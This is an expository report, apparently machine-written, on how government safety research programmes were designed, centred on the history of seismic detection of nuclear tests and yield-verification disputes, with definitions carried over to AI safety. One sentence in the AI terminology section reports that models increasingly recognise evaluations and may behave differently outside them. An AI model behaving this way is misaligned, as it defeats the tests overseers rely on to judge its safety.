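# Government research programmes aimed at safety: how they were designed, what worked, and what carries over to AI

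## What a government safety research programme is

A government safety research programme is publicly funded, coordinated research and development meant to reduce harm or provide a way to check for it, rather than to create a new capability. Its product might be a network of seismometers that can tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, a stockpile of vaccine against an anthrax attack, or a body of scholarship on who may see a person's genetic test results. The better-known large government projects are capability programmes, which coordinate research to make something new possible. Examples include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon.

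The words "intended product" matter because a safety programme usually does create new abilities in the everyday sense. For example, seismologists may become able to detect smaller explosions. The difference is why the government pays. A defence department buys the better seismometer because other countries might test bombs, and would have little use for it if nobody did. Because the definition rests on intention, a programme that fails completely still counts. The definition excludes a company's own safety team, which is not a government programme, and an inspectorate that applies settled methods, which does no research.

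Some safety programmes produce things that protect people directly, such as vaccines. Others provide verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping to a rule it has accepted. A detector of secret nuclear tests, for example, lets governments agree to a ban with some confidence that they would notice a breach, although it cannot prevent a test.

### How safety programmes differ from capability programmes

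The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 and Apollo from 1960 to 1973. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compared them with the energy research that the US government began after the oil crises of the 1970s, which many people regarded as less successful. Total spending does not explain the difference. In 2008 dollars, energy research had cost $118 billion over 35 years, while the bomb cost $22 billion and Apollo $98 billion, although the two earlier projects took a larger share of the federal budget in their peak years. The programmes differed more clearly in their goals and customers. The bomb and the Moon landing were single, easily stated goals, and the government itself wanted the result. Energy research had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and its results were of little use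 unless private buyers wanted them.

Both capability programmes began with a threat and responded by setting an engineering goal. Fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to try to build its own, and alarm at Soviet successes in space led it to aim for a Moon landing. Each programme ended in a demonstration that made it obvious the engineering had worked. A plutonium bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969.

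A safety programme also starts from a threat, but it succeeds when something does not happen, which makes its target harder to choose. Engineers cannot work to a specification of "no nuclear attack", so managers need a measurable substitute and an argument that it bears on the harm. For a monitoring system, one substitute is the detection threshold, the smallest event that the system finds with a stated probability. Engineers can work to lower it, but how low it needs to be depends on how large a secret test would have to be before it mattered to anyone's security, which seismology cannot determine. The target may also move, and the work can last much longer than the Manhattan Project, which was over in five years. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), successive treaties pushed the American seismic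 programme towards ever more demanding goals, and the work that began in 1959 was still going on in 1997.

Judging the result is harder too. The National Academy of Sciences' *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012), a review of how the Pentagon measured its work on securing foreign weapons, states that "metrics cannot measure something that does not happen." Officials can count dismantled missiles, but they can't count the attacks that the dismantling prevented. For that they have to use proxy measures, which are indirect signs, as a doctor uses cholesterol level as a sign of heart-disease risk. The proxies come from a model of what leads to danger, and if the model is wrong, they can all improve while the danger stays the same. Officials would really like to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme.

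The history of the atomic bomb shows why it is easier to demonstrate that a weapon works than that a defence does. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, points out that the project grew out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany never committed the resources to build one. Despite this mistaken assumption, the project counted as a technical success because the American bomb exploded. If the same money had gone into a defence against German atomic attack, no attack would have come, and the defenders could have taken the credit. An observer who looked only at the outcome could not have known whether the defence was effective or unnecessary.

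Voters may also see no reason to reward politicians for funding a successful safety programme, because a danger it averted can look, in hindsight, as if it had never been serious. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though, by the study's estimate, a dollar of preparedness saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. Politicians who respond to that pattern will underinvest in prevention.

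In more recent large national surveys, however, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short found that a clear majority of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief (*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, 2024). Respondents also preferred hypothetical candidates who pursued prevention, and real ballot measures on it passed about as often as other ballot measures. These findings are compatible with the earlier study, which measured how people voted, because the later one mostly measured what they wanted. Voters may favour prevention but seldom hear who provided it, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. If Gilens and colleagues are right, poor publicity and officials who misjudge what the public wants are bigger obstacles than public hostility. Both studies concern familiar disasters such as floods and storms, and the later one also covers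 epidemics. Public support is less certain for protection against something that no voter has lived through.

Capability programmes also have political troubles, but the Manhattan Project largely escaped them, which makes it a poor standard of comparison. Its managers kept most of Congress ignorant of what the money was for. Wellerstein recounts that Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy. A safety programme that depends on university scientists, drug companies or a foreign government can hardly be kept that secret.

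### Four American cases

Since 1959 the US government has paid for at least four large safety programmes, which differ a good deal from one another.

The Department of Defense started a research programme on monitoring nuclear tests, called VELA, in September 1959 and ran it through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The goals were to detect smaller explosions, find reliable ways of identifying them, and develop techniques for on-site inspection, in which inspectors visit the place where they suspect a violation. VELA paid for large arrays of seismometers and for studies by universities and the Air Force to interpret the recordings. It also paid for satellites to detect nuclear explosions, but the seismic work matters most here for the history of verification. ARPA's formal role ended in 1996, when other parts of the government took over the research.

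Cooperative Threat Reduction was mostly engineering and security work, with some research attached. Congress created it in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Nikitin and Woolf, 2014) traces its growth from an emergency Defense Department measure into a group of programmes that the Energy, State and Homeland Security departments also ran. The United States paid to destroy missiles and chemical weapons, guard warheads and nuclear material, and give weapons scientists peaceful work. Later it paid for disease surveillance in countries that had never had Soviet weapons. The National Academy of Sciences judged that by 2012 the programme had shifted from known sources of risk towards potential ones. This report includes the programme despite its small share of research, because by a stricter standard the Manhattan Project would hardly count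 as research either. Los Alamos, the project's scientific centre, accounted for about 4% of its spending, and the plants that made uranium and plutonium for about 80%.

The ethics programme of the Human Genome Project funded scholarship. The genome project was a capability programme that ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to read the whole of human DNA. Its two American sponsors, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, gave a fixed share of their genome budgets to research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes grants to lawyers, ethicists and social scientists who studied questions such as genetic privacy and discrimination by employers and insurers. The programme produced thousands of articles and books, and some policy proposals. It fits the definition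 most loosely of the four cases, since a book on discrimination reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. The programme has outlived the genome project, and in May 2026 the National Human Genome Research Institute proposed further grants in *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026).

Pandemic preparedness combined research, purchase and stockpiling. The main American programme began in 2004 with Project BioShield, which let the Department of Health and Human Services promise to buy medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests or devices for use in an outbreak or attack) years before they were ready. The first concern was terrorism, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014) explains, and the early purchases were for protection against threats such as anthrax, smallpox and nerve agents. Congress later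 created a separate authority in the department, BARDA, to support products at an earlier stage of development, and moved some of the BioShield money to basic research and pandemic influenza preparations.

The four also differed in whose cooperation they needed. Seismologists could record a distant explosion without the consent of the country that set it off, but an American contractor needed Russia's permission to dismantle a Russian missile. The vaccine programme depended on companies that had other ways to make money. The genome scholars could write what they liked, but they needed scientists and officials to read it. A method that worked in one programme may therefore fail in another, even if it is technically sound, because it lacks the cooperation it needs.

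### The tasks in common

For all their differences, anyone who sets up a programme of this kind has to do roughly the following.

1. Set a target that people can measure before a disaster happens.
2. Test the methods, both on cases where the testers already know the answer and against an opponent who is trying to cheat.
3. Gain access. The weapons, laboratories or records often belong to somebody with good reasons to keep outsiders away.
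4. Choose a way to pay. A legislature can create a set-aside, a fixed share of a larger budget reserved for one purpose. It can also pay for research as scientists do it, which is push funding, or promise to buy the result if somebody produces it, which is pull funding.
5. Keep the money coming in the years when nothing goes wrong.
6. Measure how much harm the programme prevented.

The tasks are listed in this order for convenience, but they affect one another. For example, the terms of access may rule out the best method, and a badly chosen target leaves the evaluators with nothing useful to measure.

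### Terms from artificial intelligence

Governments that pay for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same tasks, and the field has its own vocabulary. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, uses the word more broadly to include the software and data centres involved.

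A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a fixed compute threshold, and adds that the boundary moves as the technology and the conditions of its use change. This is a practical problem for a safety programme because a method that works on this year's frontier models may not work on their successors. The physics of an underground explosion, by contrast, was the same in 1990 as in 1960.

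Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues use the word for the result, a model's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms. In their definition, the humans may be developers, users or society as a whole.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers may run it before or after the model's release. Evaluations have become harder to rely on because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently once it is over.

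## Setting a target for detecting nuclear tests

The American programme for detecting nuclear tests grew out of the political aim of ending testing by treaty. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. By the mid-1950s both superpowers accepted that they had to discuss a ban. The Soviet government initially wanted to stop testing and arrange the checking later, but the American government wanted to know that checking was possible before it signed anything. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study the problem. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter and not a scientific one, but he agreed to the study in May.

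The resulting Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical issues in a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), describes underground explosions as by far the conference's hardest problem. Tests in the air or the sea can be detected from sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep enough underground explosion releases no debris and can be detected at a distance only from seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The delegates had records of only one such explosion, an American test in Nevada called Rainier. Its yield, the energy it released, was equivalent to 1.7 kilotons (kt) of TNT.

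### Three plans for one network

A monitoring network has to detect an event and then identify it as an earthquake or an explosion. In 1958 the only accepted way to tell them apart was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should move up first. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground moves down first. A downward first movement would therefore show that the event was an earthquake, provided it stood out from the background trembling of the earth.

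The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, the conference's term for monitoring stations. It spaced them according to how far the sound of an atmospheric test would carry, and expected existing earthquake stations to deal with underground tests. Jacobson and Stein (1966) report in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based on the conference records and interviews with participants, that Western scientists calculated the posts alone would detect and identify 90% of underground explosions of 20 kt, half of those of 5 kt and only 5% of those of 1 kt. The Western scientists also refused to rely on stations staffed entirely by the country under suspicion, because switching a few wires could make a seismograph record an upward first motion as a downward one.

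Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, worked backwards from the desired result to the network. They calculated that detecting and identifying 90% of 1 kt explosions would take about 650 stations, if five stations had to record a clear first motion. The head of the Soviet delegation, Yevgeni Fedorov, made clear that his government would not accept that many.

William Penney, who led the British delegation, then proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He estimated that the network would correctly identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to explosions of 5 kt or more, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to 1 kt. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on this design.

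The 5 kt target therefore came from a negotiation among scientists. The American delegates had no instructions about how large a secret test their government could tolerate, because Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told them to treat the job as purely technical. When the British plan was being discussed, James Fisk, who chaired the American delegation, tried to learn from Washington whether the risk it left was acceptable. According to Jacobson and Stein, he could not get an answer.

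### Threshold, stations and inspections

No network would identify everything, so somebody would have to visit the sites of the events that remained in doubt. The number of visits depends on the other choices, roughly as follows:

inspections per year = earthquakes above the threshold × share left unidentified × share of those that inspectors visit

Lowering the threshold steeply increases the number of earthquakes above it, because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. By American estimates of the time, the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above seismic magnitude 4.75 and about 600 above magnitude 4.0. (Seismic magnitude measures the size of the ground waves on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a tenfold increase.) A lower threshold also increases the share of earthquakes left unidentified, because the first motion of a weak signal is easily lost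 in background noise. Adding stations reduces that share, because more of them are close enough to record a clear signal.

A government could therefore choose between a dense network with few inspections, a sparse one with many, and a treaty that did not cover smaller tests. The Soviet Union feared that both stations and inspections would be used for espionage. Under the British plan, the conference expected between 20 (the Soviet estimate) and 100 (the American estimate) unidentified events a year worldwide at 5 kt and above.

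### How new data upset the estimates

These figures stood for about four months. In October 1958, just before diplomatic negotiations opened and a one-year pause in testing began, the United States held a series of tests in Nevada called Hardtack II. Two of the underground explosions, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (19 kt), gave seismologists useful new records. On 5 January 1959 the American delegation told its Soviet counterpart that identifying explosions would be harder than the experts had thought.

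One reason was that analysts had overestimated Rainier's magnitude. They had averaged the readings of seven nearby stations and disregarded three others at similar distances that had recorded nothing. Hardtack II showed that the seven readings were unusually large, and the analysts cut their estimate from 4.25 to 4.06. This meant that a 1.7 kt explosion resembled a smaller earthquake than they had thought, and there are several times as many earthquakes of that size. The analysts also concluded from the new records that first motion had to be three times as large as the background noise to be reliable, whereas the conference had assumed a factor of two. Together, these changes raised the yield at which the British network would reach its 90% level from 5 kt to about 20 kt.

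Soviet scientists pointed out that the revision of Rainier's magnitude was smaller than seismologists' margin of error of 0.4 for such estimates, but the revision still had large consequences for policy. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, testified to Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from explosions of 5 kt. He expected 100 to 500 of them to occur in the Soviet Union and China, although Jacobson and Stein give the upper figure as 600. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number for the two countries was approximately zero.

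Richards and Zavales trace the forecast to several estimates that all erred in the same direction. Romney assumed that about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur worldwide each year, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He thought a dense global network would work reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but later experience suggested 3 to 3.5, even with fewer stations. He also underestimated the strength of the signals that explosions of a given yield usually produce. The comparison is a little unfair to Romney, since part of the later improvement came from a method of identification that nobody had in 1959. But his earthquake count did not depend on that method, and it was more than twice the modern figure.

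Soviet and American scientists met again in Geneva in November and December 1959 to discuss the new data. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) uses the verbatim records to show that sharing the data did little to help them agree. The Soviet scientists excluded readings from stations at distances where seismic waves are weak, while the Americans insisted on using all the readings. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a 1 kt explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000. The scientists split by nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. Barth found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had instructed the Americans to disagree. So few explosions had been recorded that experts could defend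 very different conclusions in good faith.

### The Berkner panel and Vela Uniform

By then the US government had decided to pay for better data. In December 1958 Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, had appointed a panel to study whether technology could restore the capability that the Conference of Experts had promised. Its chairman was Lloyd Berkner, the head of a consortium of research universities. The panel reported in March 1959. Jacobson and Stein reproduce its estimates of the number of earthquakes across all continents that the Geneva network would fail to identify each year.

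| Estimate | Equivalent to 5 kt or more | 10 kt or more | 20 kt or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | not given | not given |
| Same network, after Hardtack II | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Same network with improvements possible in 1959 | 300 | 40 | 15 |

According to the table, a government that raised its threshold from 5 kt to 20 kt after Hardtack II would have cut the number of doubtful events by a factor of 25. Better equipment and methods at the same stations would have cut the number at 5 kt by a factor of five.

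To get those improvements, the panel advised increasing the seismometers at each post from 10 to 100 and using other evidence besides first motion. It also proposed unstaffed stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions, which it thought could identify 98% of events equivalent to 1 kt. For the longer term, it advised funding basic seismology, which up to 1960 had received only about $0.7 million a year in national support in the United States. The panel outlined budgets of about $18 million a year, with another $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. Richards and Zavales report that the government spent the recommended sums on seismology, but not on nuclear explosions for research.

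The money went through Vela Uniform, the part of the VELA programme that dealt with underground tests. Eisenhower announced a major expansion of it in May 1960. In *Vela Uniform*, a summary for petroleum geologists, Bates (1961) put spending at $10 million in the first fiscal year and an annual rate of about $66 million in the second, which made it the largest earth science project in the country. The $66 million rate covered much more than the basic research in the Berkner budget, including prototype stations and a programme of test explosions. The managers invited proposals from universities and companies at home and abroad, and their stated goal was to improve detection and identification markedly within two years.

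Much of the early work went into obtaining comparable records. In 1958, seismologists worked at a few dozen institutions, kept their paper records to themselves and used instruments that responded to different ranges of vibration, so the same reading might mean different things at different stations. Under Vela, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey built the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. The stations recorded continuously on photographic paper in the same format.

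The United States reportedly presented the network to host countries as an advance in basic seismology, without telling them its full surveillance purpose. The stations did advance seismology. They recorded earthquakes around the world, and their data supported the theory of global tectonics, which transformed the earth sciences in the 1960s by explaining how large pieces of the earth's outer shell move. But the Soviet bloc countries, China and France declined to take part, so the network was thinnest where American officials most wanted coverage.

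### The quarrel over inspections

In 1962 Vela produced results that mattered to the negotiations. Earlier counts of Soviet earthquakes were extrapolated from records made in 1932 and 1936. With better data, seismologists lowered their estimate of the number of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40, and of those above 4.0 from about 600 to 170. They also found that a seismometer in a deep borehole was five to ten times as sensitive as one at the surface. In May several of the new standard stations picked up a French underground test in Algeria, which showed that distant stations could detect an explosion of 30 to 50 kt.

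These findings changed the American position indirectly. In 1960 the United States had proposed to ban only underground tests that produced a magnitude of 4.75 or more. It wanted inspectors to visit about 30% of unidentified events, which it expected would require some 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union. By 1962 the estimate of unidentified Soviet events above that magnitude had fallen from between 60 and 100 a year to between 10 and 15. If the threshold had remained in place, a quota of 12 to 20 inspections would have covered nearly all of them. But in March 1962 the United States had replaced the threshold with a harder target, a ban on all tests, under which it expected 50 to 75 unidentified events.

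The United States then lowered its demand to between 8 and 10 inspections a year. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three. Jacobson and Stein trace the offer to a misunderstanding. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat in October that a small number would be enough. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had separately told Fedorov that if the Soviet Union accepted a few inspections, the United States could probably reduce its own figure. Khrushchev later said he had understood that three would be enough and had persuaded his Council of Ministers to agree on that basis. Dean maintained he had mentioned only 8 to 10, and when Kennedy repeated those figures, Khrushchev felt betrayed. Talks on the subject ended in January 1963 without agreement.

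If inspectors had chosen at random among 50 to 75 doubtful events, ten visits would have given them a 13% to 20% chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and three visits a 4% to 6% chance. The United States expected to use its own intelligence to choose where to look, which would have improved the odds by an amount nobody could calculate. Neither side had a technical argument for why eight inspections would be sufficient and three useless. American negotiators also wanted to settle how large an area inspectors could search and what equipment they could use, but the Soviet side refused to discuss such details until the United States had accepted the Soviet quota.

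In July 1963 the two governments and Britain settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no verification provisions and left underground testing legal. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### The method that worked

The Vela researchers still lacked a reliable discriminant, a measurable feature that separates explosions from earthquakes. First motion had proved a poor one, because the first wave often rises so gradually out of the background noise that nobody can tell whether it initially moved up or down. Comparing two kinds of wave from the same event solved the problem.

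The fastest waves from any underground event are P-waves, which travel through the deep interior of the earth much as sound travels through air. Other waves spread along the surface and vibrate much more slowly. At a distant station, the ground takes about 20 seconds to complete one cycle of a surface wave, compared with two seconds or less for a P-wave. An explosion is a brief push from a small source, whereas an earthquake usually involves slip along a larger stretch of fault. If an earthquake and an explosion send out equally strong P-waves, the earthquake will therefore normally produce much stronger surface waves.

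The test, known as Ms:mb, has the following steps.

1. Measure the P-waves at distant stations and calculate the body-wave magnitude, mb.
2. Measure the surface waves from the same event and calculate the surface-wave magnitude, Ms.
3. Compare Ms with the value that earthquakes of the same mb usually have.
4. If Ms is far too low, treat the event as a probable explosion.

Richards and Zavales give the example of an American nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands. Its surface waves had a magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would be expected to reach about 6.1. The scale is logarithmic, so the earthquake's surface waves would have been about 160 times as large. The seismologists who made the measurements then applied the method to two events in southern Algeria and correctly identified both as explosions.

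Most cases were less clear-cut. In records from Nevada analysed in 1971, the average gap between earthquakes and explosions was 0.8 of a magnitude unit, or a factor of about six. This was enough to separate the two groups down to a body-wave magnitude below 4, and they showed no sign of merging at the lower end. The method was limited in practice because the surface waves from small explosions can be too weak for a station to record.

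Seismologists could recognise 90% of events with a body-wave magnitude of 4.5 or more as earthquakes because these occurred more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea. They needed the Ms:mb comparison only for the remaining 10%, and it could identify those. The standard network's records were good enough to do this routinely around the world, although the network would have needed more stations to cover Europe and Asia properly.

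### What the research achieved, and what it could not settle

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the capability the United States wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network that the Conference of Experts had designed. They estimate that this network, if built, would have done about ten times better still. Richards is a seismologist whose work ARPA and the Air Force supported for many years, so he is partly judging his own field's success. But the claim rests on records of real explosions and earthquakes, which other seismologists could check.

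Vela Uniform met its research target, but it took some years longer than the two its managers had announced. That was too late to secure a comprehensive test ban. Preliminary studies of surface waves appeared in 1963, but the method became established only after the treaty was in force.

It is harder to say whether an earlier discovery would have changed the treaty. It would have helped Kennedy argue for a comprehensive ban, but probably would not have won the argument alone. Doubts about seismology strengthened the ban's opponents, and a reliable way to tell explosions from earthquakes would have removed much of the case for inspecting the larger events. It would have done less about very small tests, or about decoupling, in which a country muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The military would also still have wanted to keep testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported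 even the limited treaty only on condition that the United States maintained an extensive underground test programme, and a comprehensive treaty had too little support in the Senate.

Better measurement also could not settle how much doubt a government should accept. Edward Teller, the physicist who became the best-known opponent of a ban, thought that a government that cheated would always have the advantage over those trying to catch it, so any gap in the network was a reason to refuse. Dulles had suggested in 1958 that a system might be good enough if it gave a 75% chance of catching a violation, because the risk of exposure would deter a government from trying. Even small secret tests could be useful. In 1962 the Pentagon official Paul Nitze testified that weapon designers could study most of the important principles with explosions below 3 kt.

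Richards and Zavales argue that participants in the test ban debate repeatedly confused technical and political questions. An earlier American panel, chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe, included no diplomats or political scientists, yet its April 1958 report covered the political advantages of a ban as well as detection. Opponents could then use the panel's political judgement to attack its science. Officials could also put off a decision by demanding more research, although research alone could not settle it.

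The same choice arose again in 1996, when negotiators completed a comprehensive treaty that bans every nuclear explosion, however small. No practical system can reliably detect the smallest explosions, so the National Academies' *Introduction* to a 1997 study of monitoring research calls the adequacy of verification a "political determination of the risk that is acceptable". The treaty's international network was expected to detect ordinary underground explosions of about 1 kiloton, but this was not a formal design requirement, because cost and the wish for even coverage largely determined its layout. The United States set its own researchers a separate target of detecting explosions of a few kilotons in selected parts of the world, even if the country responsible tried to hide them.

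## Testing the methods against known explosions and cheating

Before a government relies on a monitoring method, researchers need to calibrate it by measuring its error on cases with a known answer, and someone who understands the method needs to try to defeat it. American researchers did both for methods of monitoring nuclear tests. Even so, the US government spent much of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of violations, largely because of poor calibration. In 2026 it accused China of hiding a test using a method that an American physicist had worked out in 1959.

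### From magnitude to yield

Seismometers record ground waves, so analysts have to convert the size of the waves into a yield. They average the P-wave magnitude, m, from many stations and put it into a formula of the form

m = A + B log Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons, log is the logarithm to base 10, and A and B are constants fitted to past explosions of known yield. The original American constants came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, a critical history of the American debate.

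A Soviet test in March 1960 gave an early sign that the formula might not hold everywhere. Engineers fired 660 tons of TNT in an underground chamber in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported that the waves were as strong as those of a 5 kt nuclear explosion under the conditions of the Rainier test. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, refused to accept this without more details. Richards and Zavales would now expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5, so the Soviet report was probably right.

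The Americans got a similar surprise from their own Gnome test, a 3 kt explosion in New Mexico salt in December 1961. They had expected salt to produce a signal about two and a half times weaker than tuff, the volcanic rock of the earlier Nevada tests. But the signals were significantly larger than those of Logan, a 5 kt explosion in tuff. The depth calculated from the seismic data was also wrong. It was about 130 km, which would have marked Gnome as an earthquake, but the true depth was 350 m. The analysts could see these errors and look for corrections because they knew where the bomb was, which they would not have known for an explosion at a secret site.

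Seismologists later fitted separate formulas for the main test sites. Richards and Zavales quote one from 1981 for Nevada and one from 1992 for Balapan, part of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Balapan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose that the Soviet Union sets off 150 kt at Balapan and an American analyst uses the Nevada formula.

1. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08.
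2. The analyst solves 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which gives log Y = 2.67.
3. The estimated yield is 10 to the power 2.67, or about 470 kt.

The analyst is wrong by a factor of three. Any explosion at Balapan above about 44 kt would look larger than 150 kt.

The reason is that the upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P-waves passing through it, while the mantle beneath Kazakhstan absorbs less. To compare the sites, an analyst must subtract a bias correction, which for a 150 kt explosion is about 0.4 of a magnitude unit by these formulas. American seismologists had known since the mid-1960s that they needed such a correction. In 1965 the United States set off Longshot, an 80 kt explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kt.

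The bias would also have made the limit that the United States proposed for underground tests in 1960, magnitude 4.75, unequal between countries. Richards and Zavales calculate that the same magnitude would have allowed about 10 kt in Nevada but only 2.5 kt in Kazakhstan.

### Accusations under the Threshold Test Ban

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kt. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kt, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the testing country could easily detect and identify explosions of these sizes, but it was hard to measure their yields accurately enough to tell whether they exceeded the limit.

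For calibration, the treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct area, along with other technical data, but only after both had ratified it. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, although both governments said they were observing it from 1976. They exchanged the data only in June 1988.

Meanwhile, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began to report yields well above 150 kt. President Carter's administration complained privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its yield estimates needed a bias correction. They recommended one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

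The Air Force's constants were classified, but the published formulas allow a rough estimate of the effect. An analyst who applied half the correction would read a permitted 150 kt test at Balapan as about 265 kt, and any test above about 80 kt would appear to break the treaty. From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kt, but van der Vink and Paine report that all of them were within the random scatter expected if the Soviet Union had kept to the limit.

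American officials described their yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150 kt explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kt. Some of that uncertainty was random, and analysts could reduce it by averaging over many tests or by combining different kinds of seismic wave. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, give a combined factor of 1.5. Averaging does not remove bias, so if every estimate is too high, collecting more data makes innocent behaviour look like consistent cheating.

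Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who wanted to continue testing exploited this uncertainty. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might really be as large as 300 kt. But a 300 kt test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kt or below, and about the same chance of being measured above 600 kt. A government planning to cheat could not choose whether the measurement would be too low or too high. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency testified that violations were likely, on the grounds that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, although this was not evidence that the Soviets had cheated.

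They also object to President Reagan's proposed remedy, which was to renegotiate the treaty around a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. The administration predicted that this would measure an explosion's yield to within a factor of 1.3. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods could do about as well. CORRTEX also needs advance preparation at a known site, so it could not help police a complete test ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote that year that officials who opposed a complete ban saw these limitations as virtues, because time spent on CORRTEX would stave off pressure for a ban. The administration had also rejected a proposal for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining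 that seismologists had no data from there.

A joint experiment in August and September 1988 embarrassed CORRTEX's supporters. Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the technique measure an American explosion, and the *Washington Post* reported readings of 155 to 163 kt. The American negotiator said that the yield was clearly below 150 kt. The Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kt. The high readings were within the technique's stated error, as van der Vink and Paine acknowledge, but so were the estimates for the Soviet tests that had led to American accusations.

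The other side has a serious case. The United States had never set off a bomb of known yield at the Soviet sites, so it had to infer the correction from indirect evidence. If the error was a factor of two, a single 200 kt test would have had about one chance in five of being measured at 150 kt or less. Presidents Nixon and Ford had accepted this risk because they thought an occasional breach would bring little military advantage. Pentagon witnesses replied in 1987 that Soviet warheads had become smaller since 1974, so a test at 300 to 450 kt would now be useful. A monitoring agency that mainly fears missing a violation also has good reason to choose a low correction. Finally, the insistence on CORRTEX persuaded the Soviet Union to accept foreign instruments beside its bombs, a precedent that van der Vink and Paine themselves value.

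These arguments justify asking for better measurements, but not the accusations. A deliberately cautious correction suits a warning because it reduces the chance of missing a large test, but for the same reason it can't support a charge of cheating. It is harder to establish that officials acted in bad faith. Gaffney's article is good evidence that some did, but it doesn't show what the Air Force's scientific reviewers intended. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan, and van der Vink worked for a university consortium that was installing more, so both had a stake in the reputation of seismic monitoring.

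In 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration stopped referring to "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

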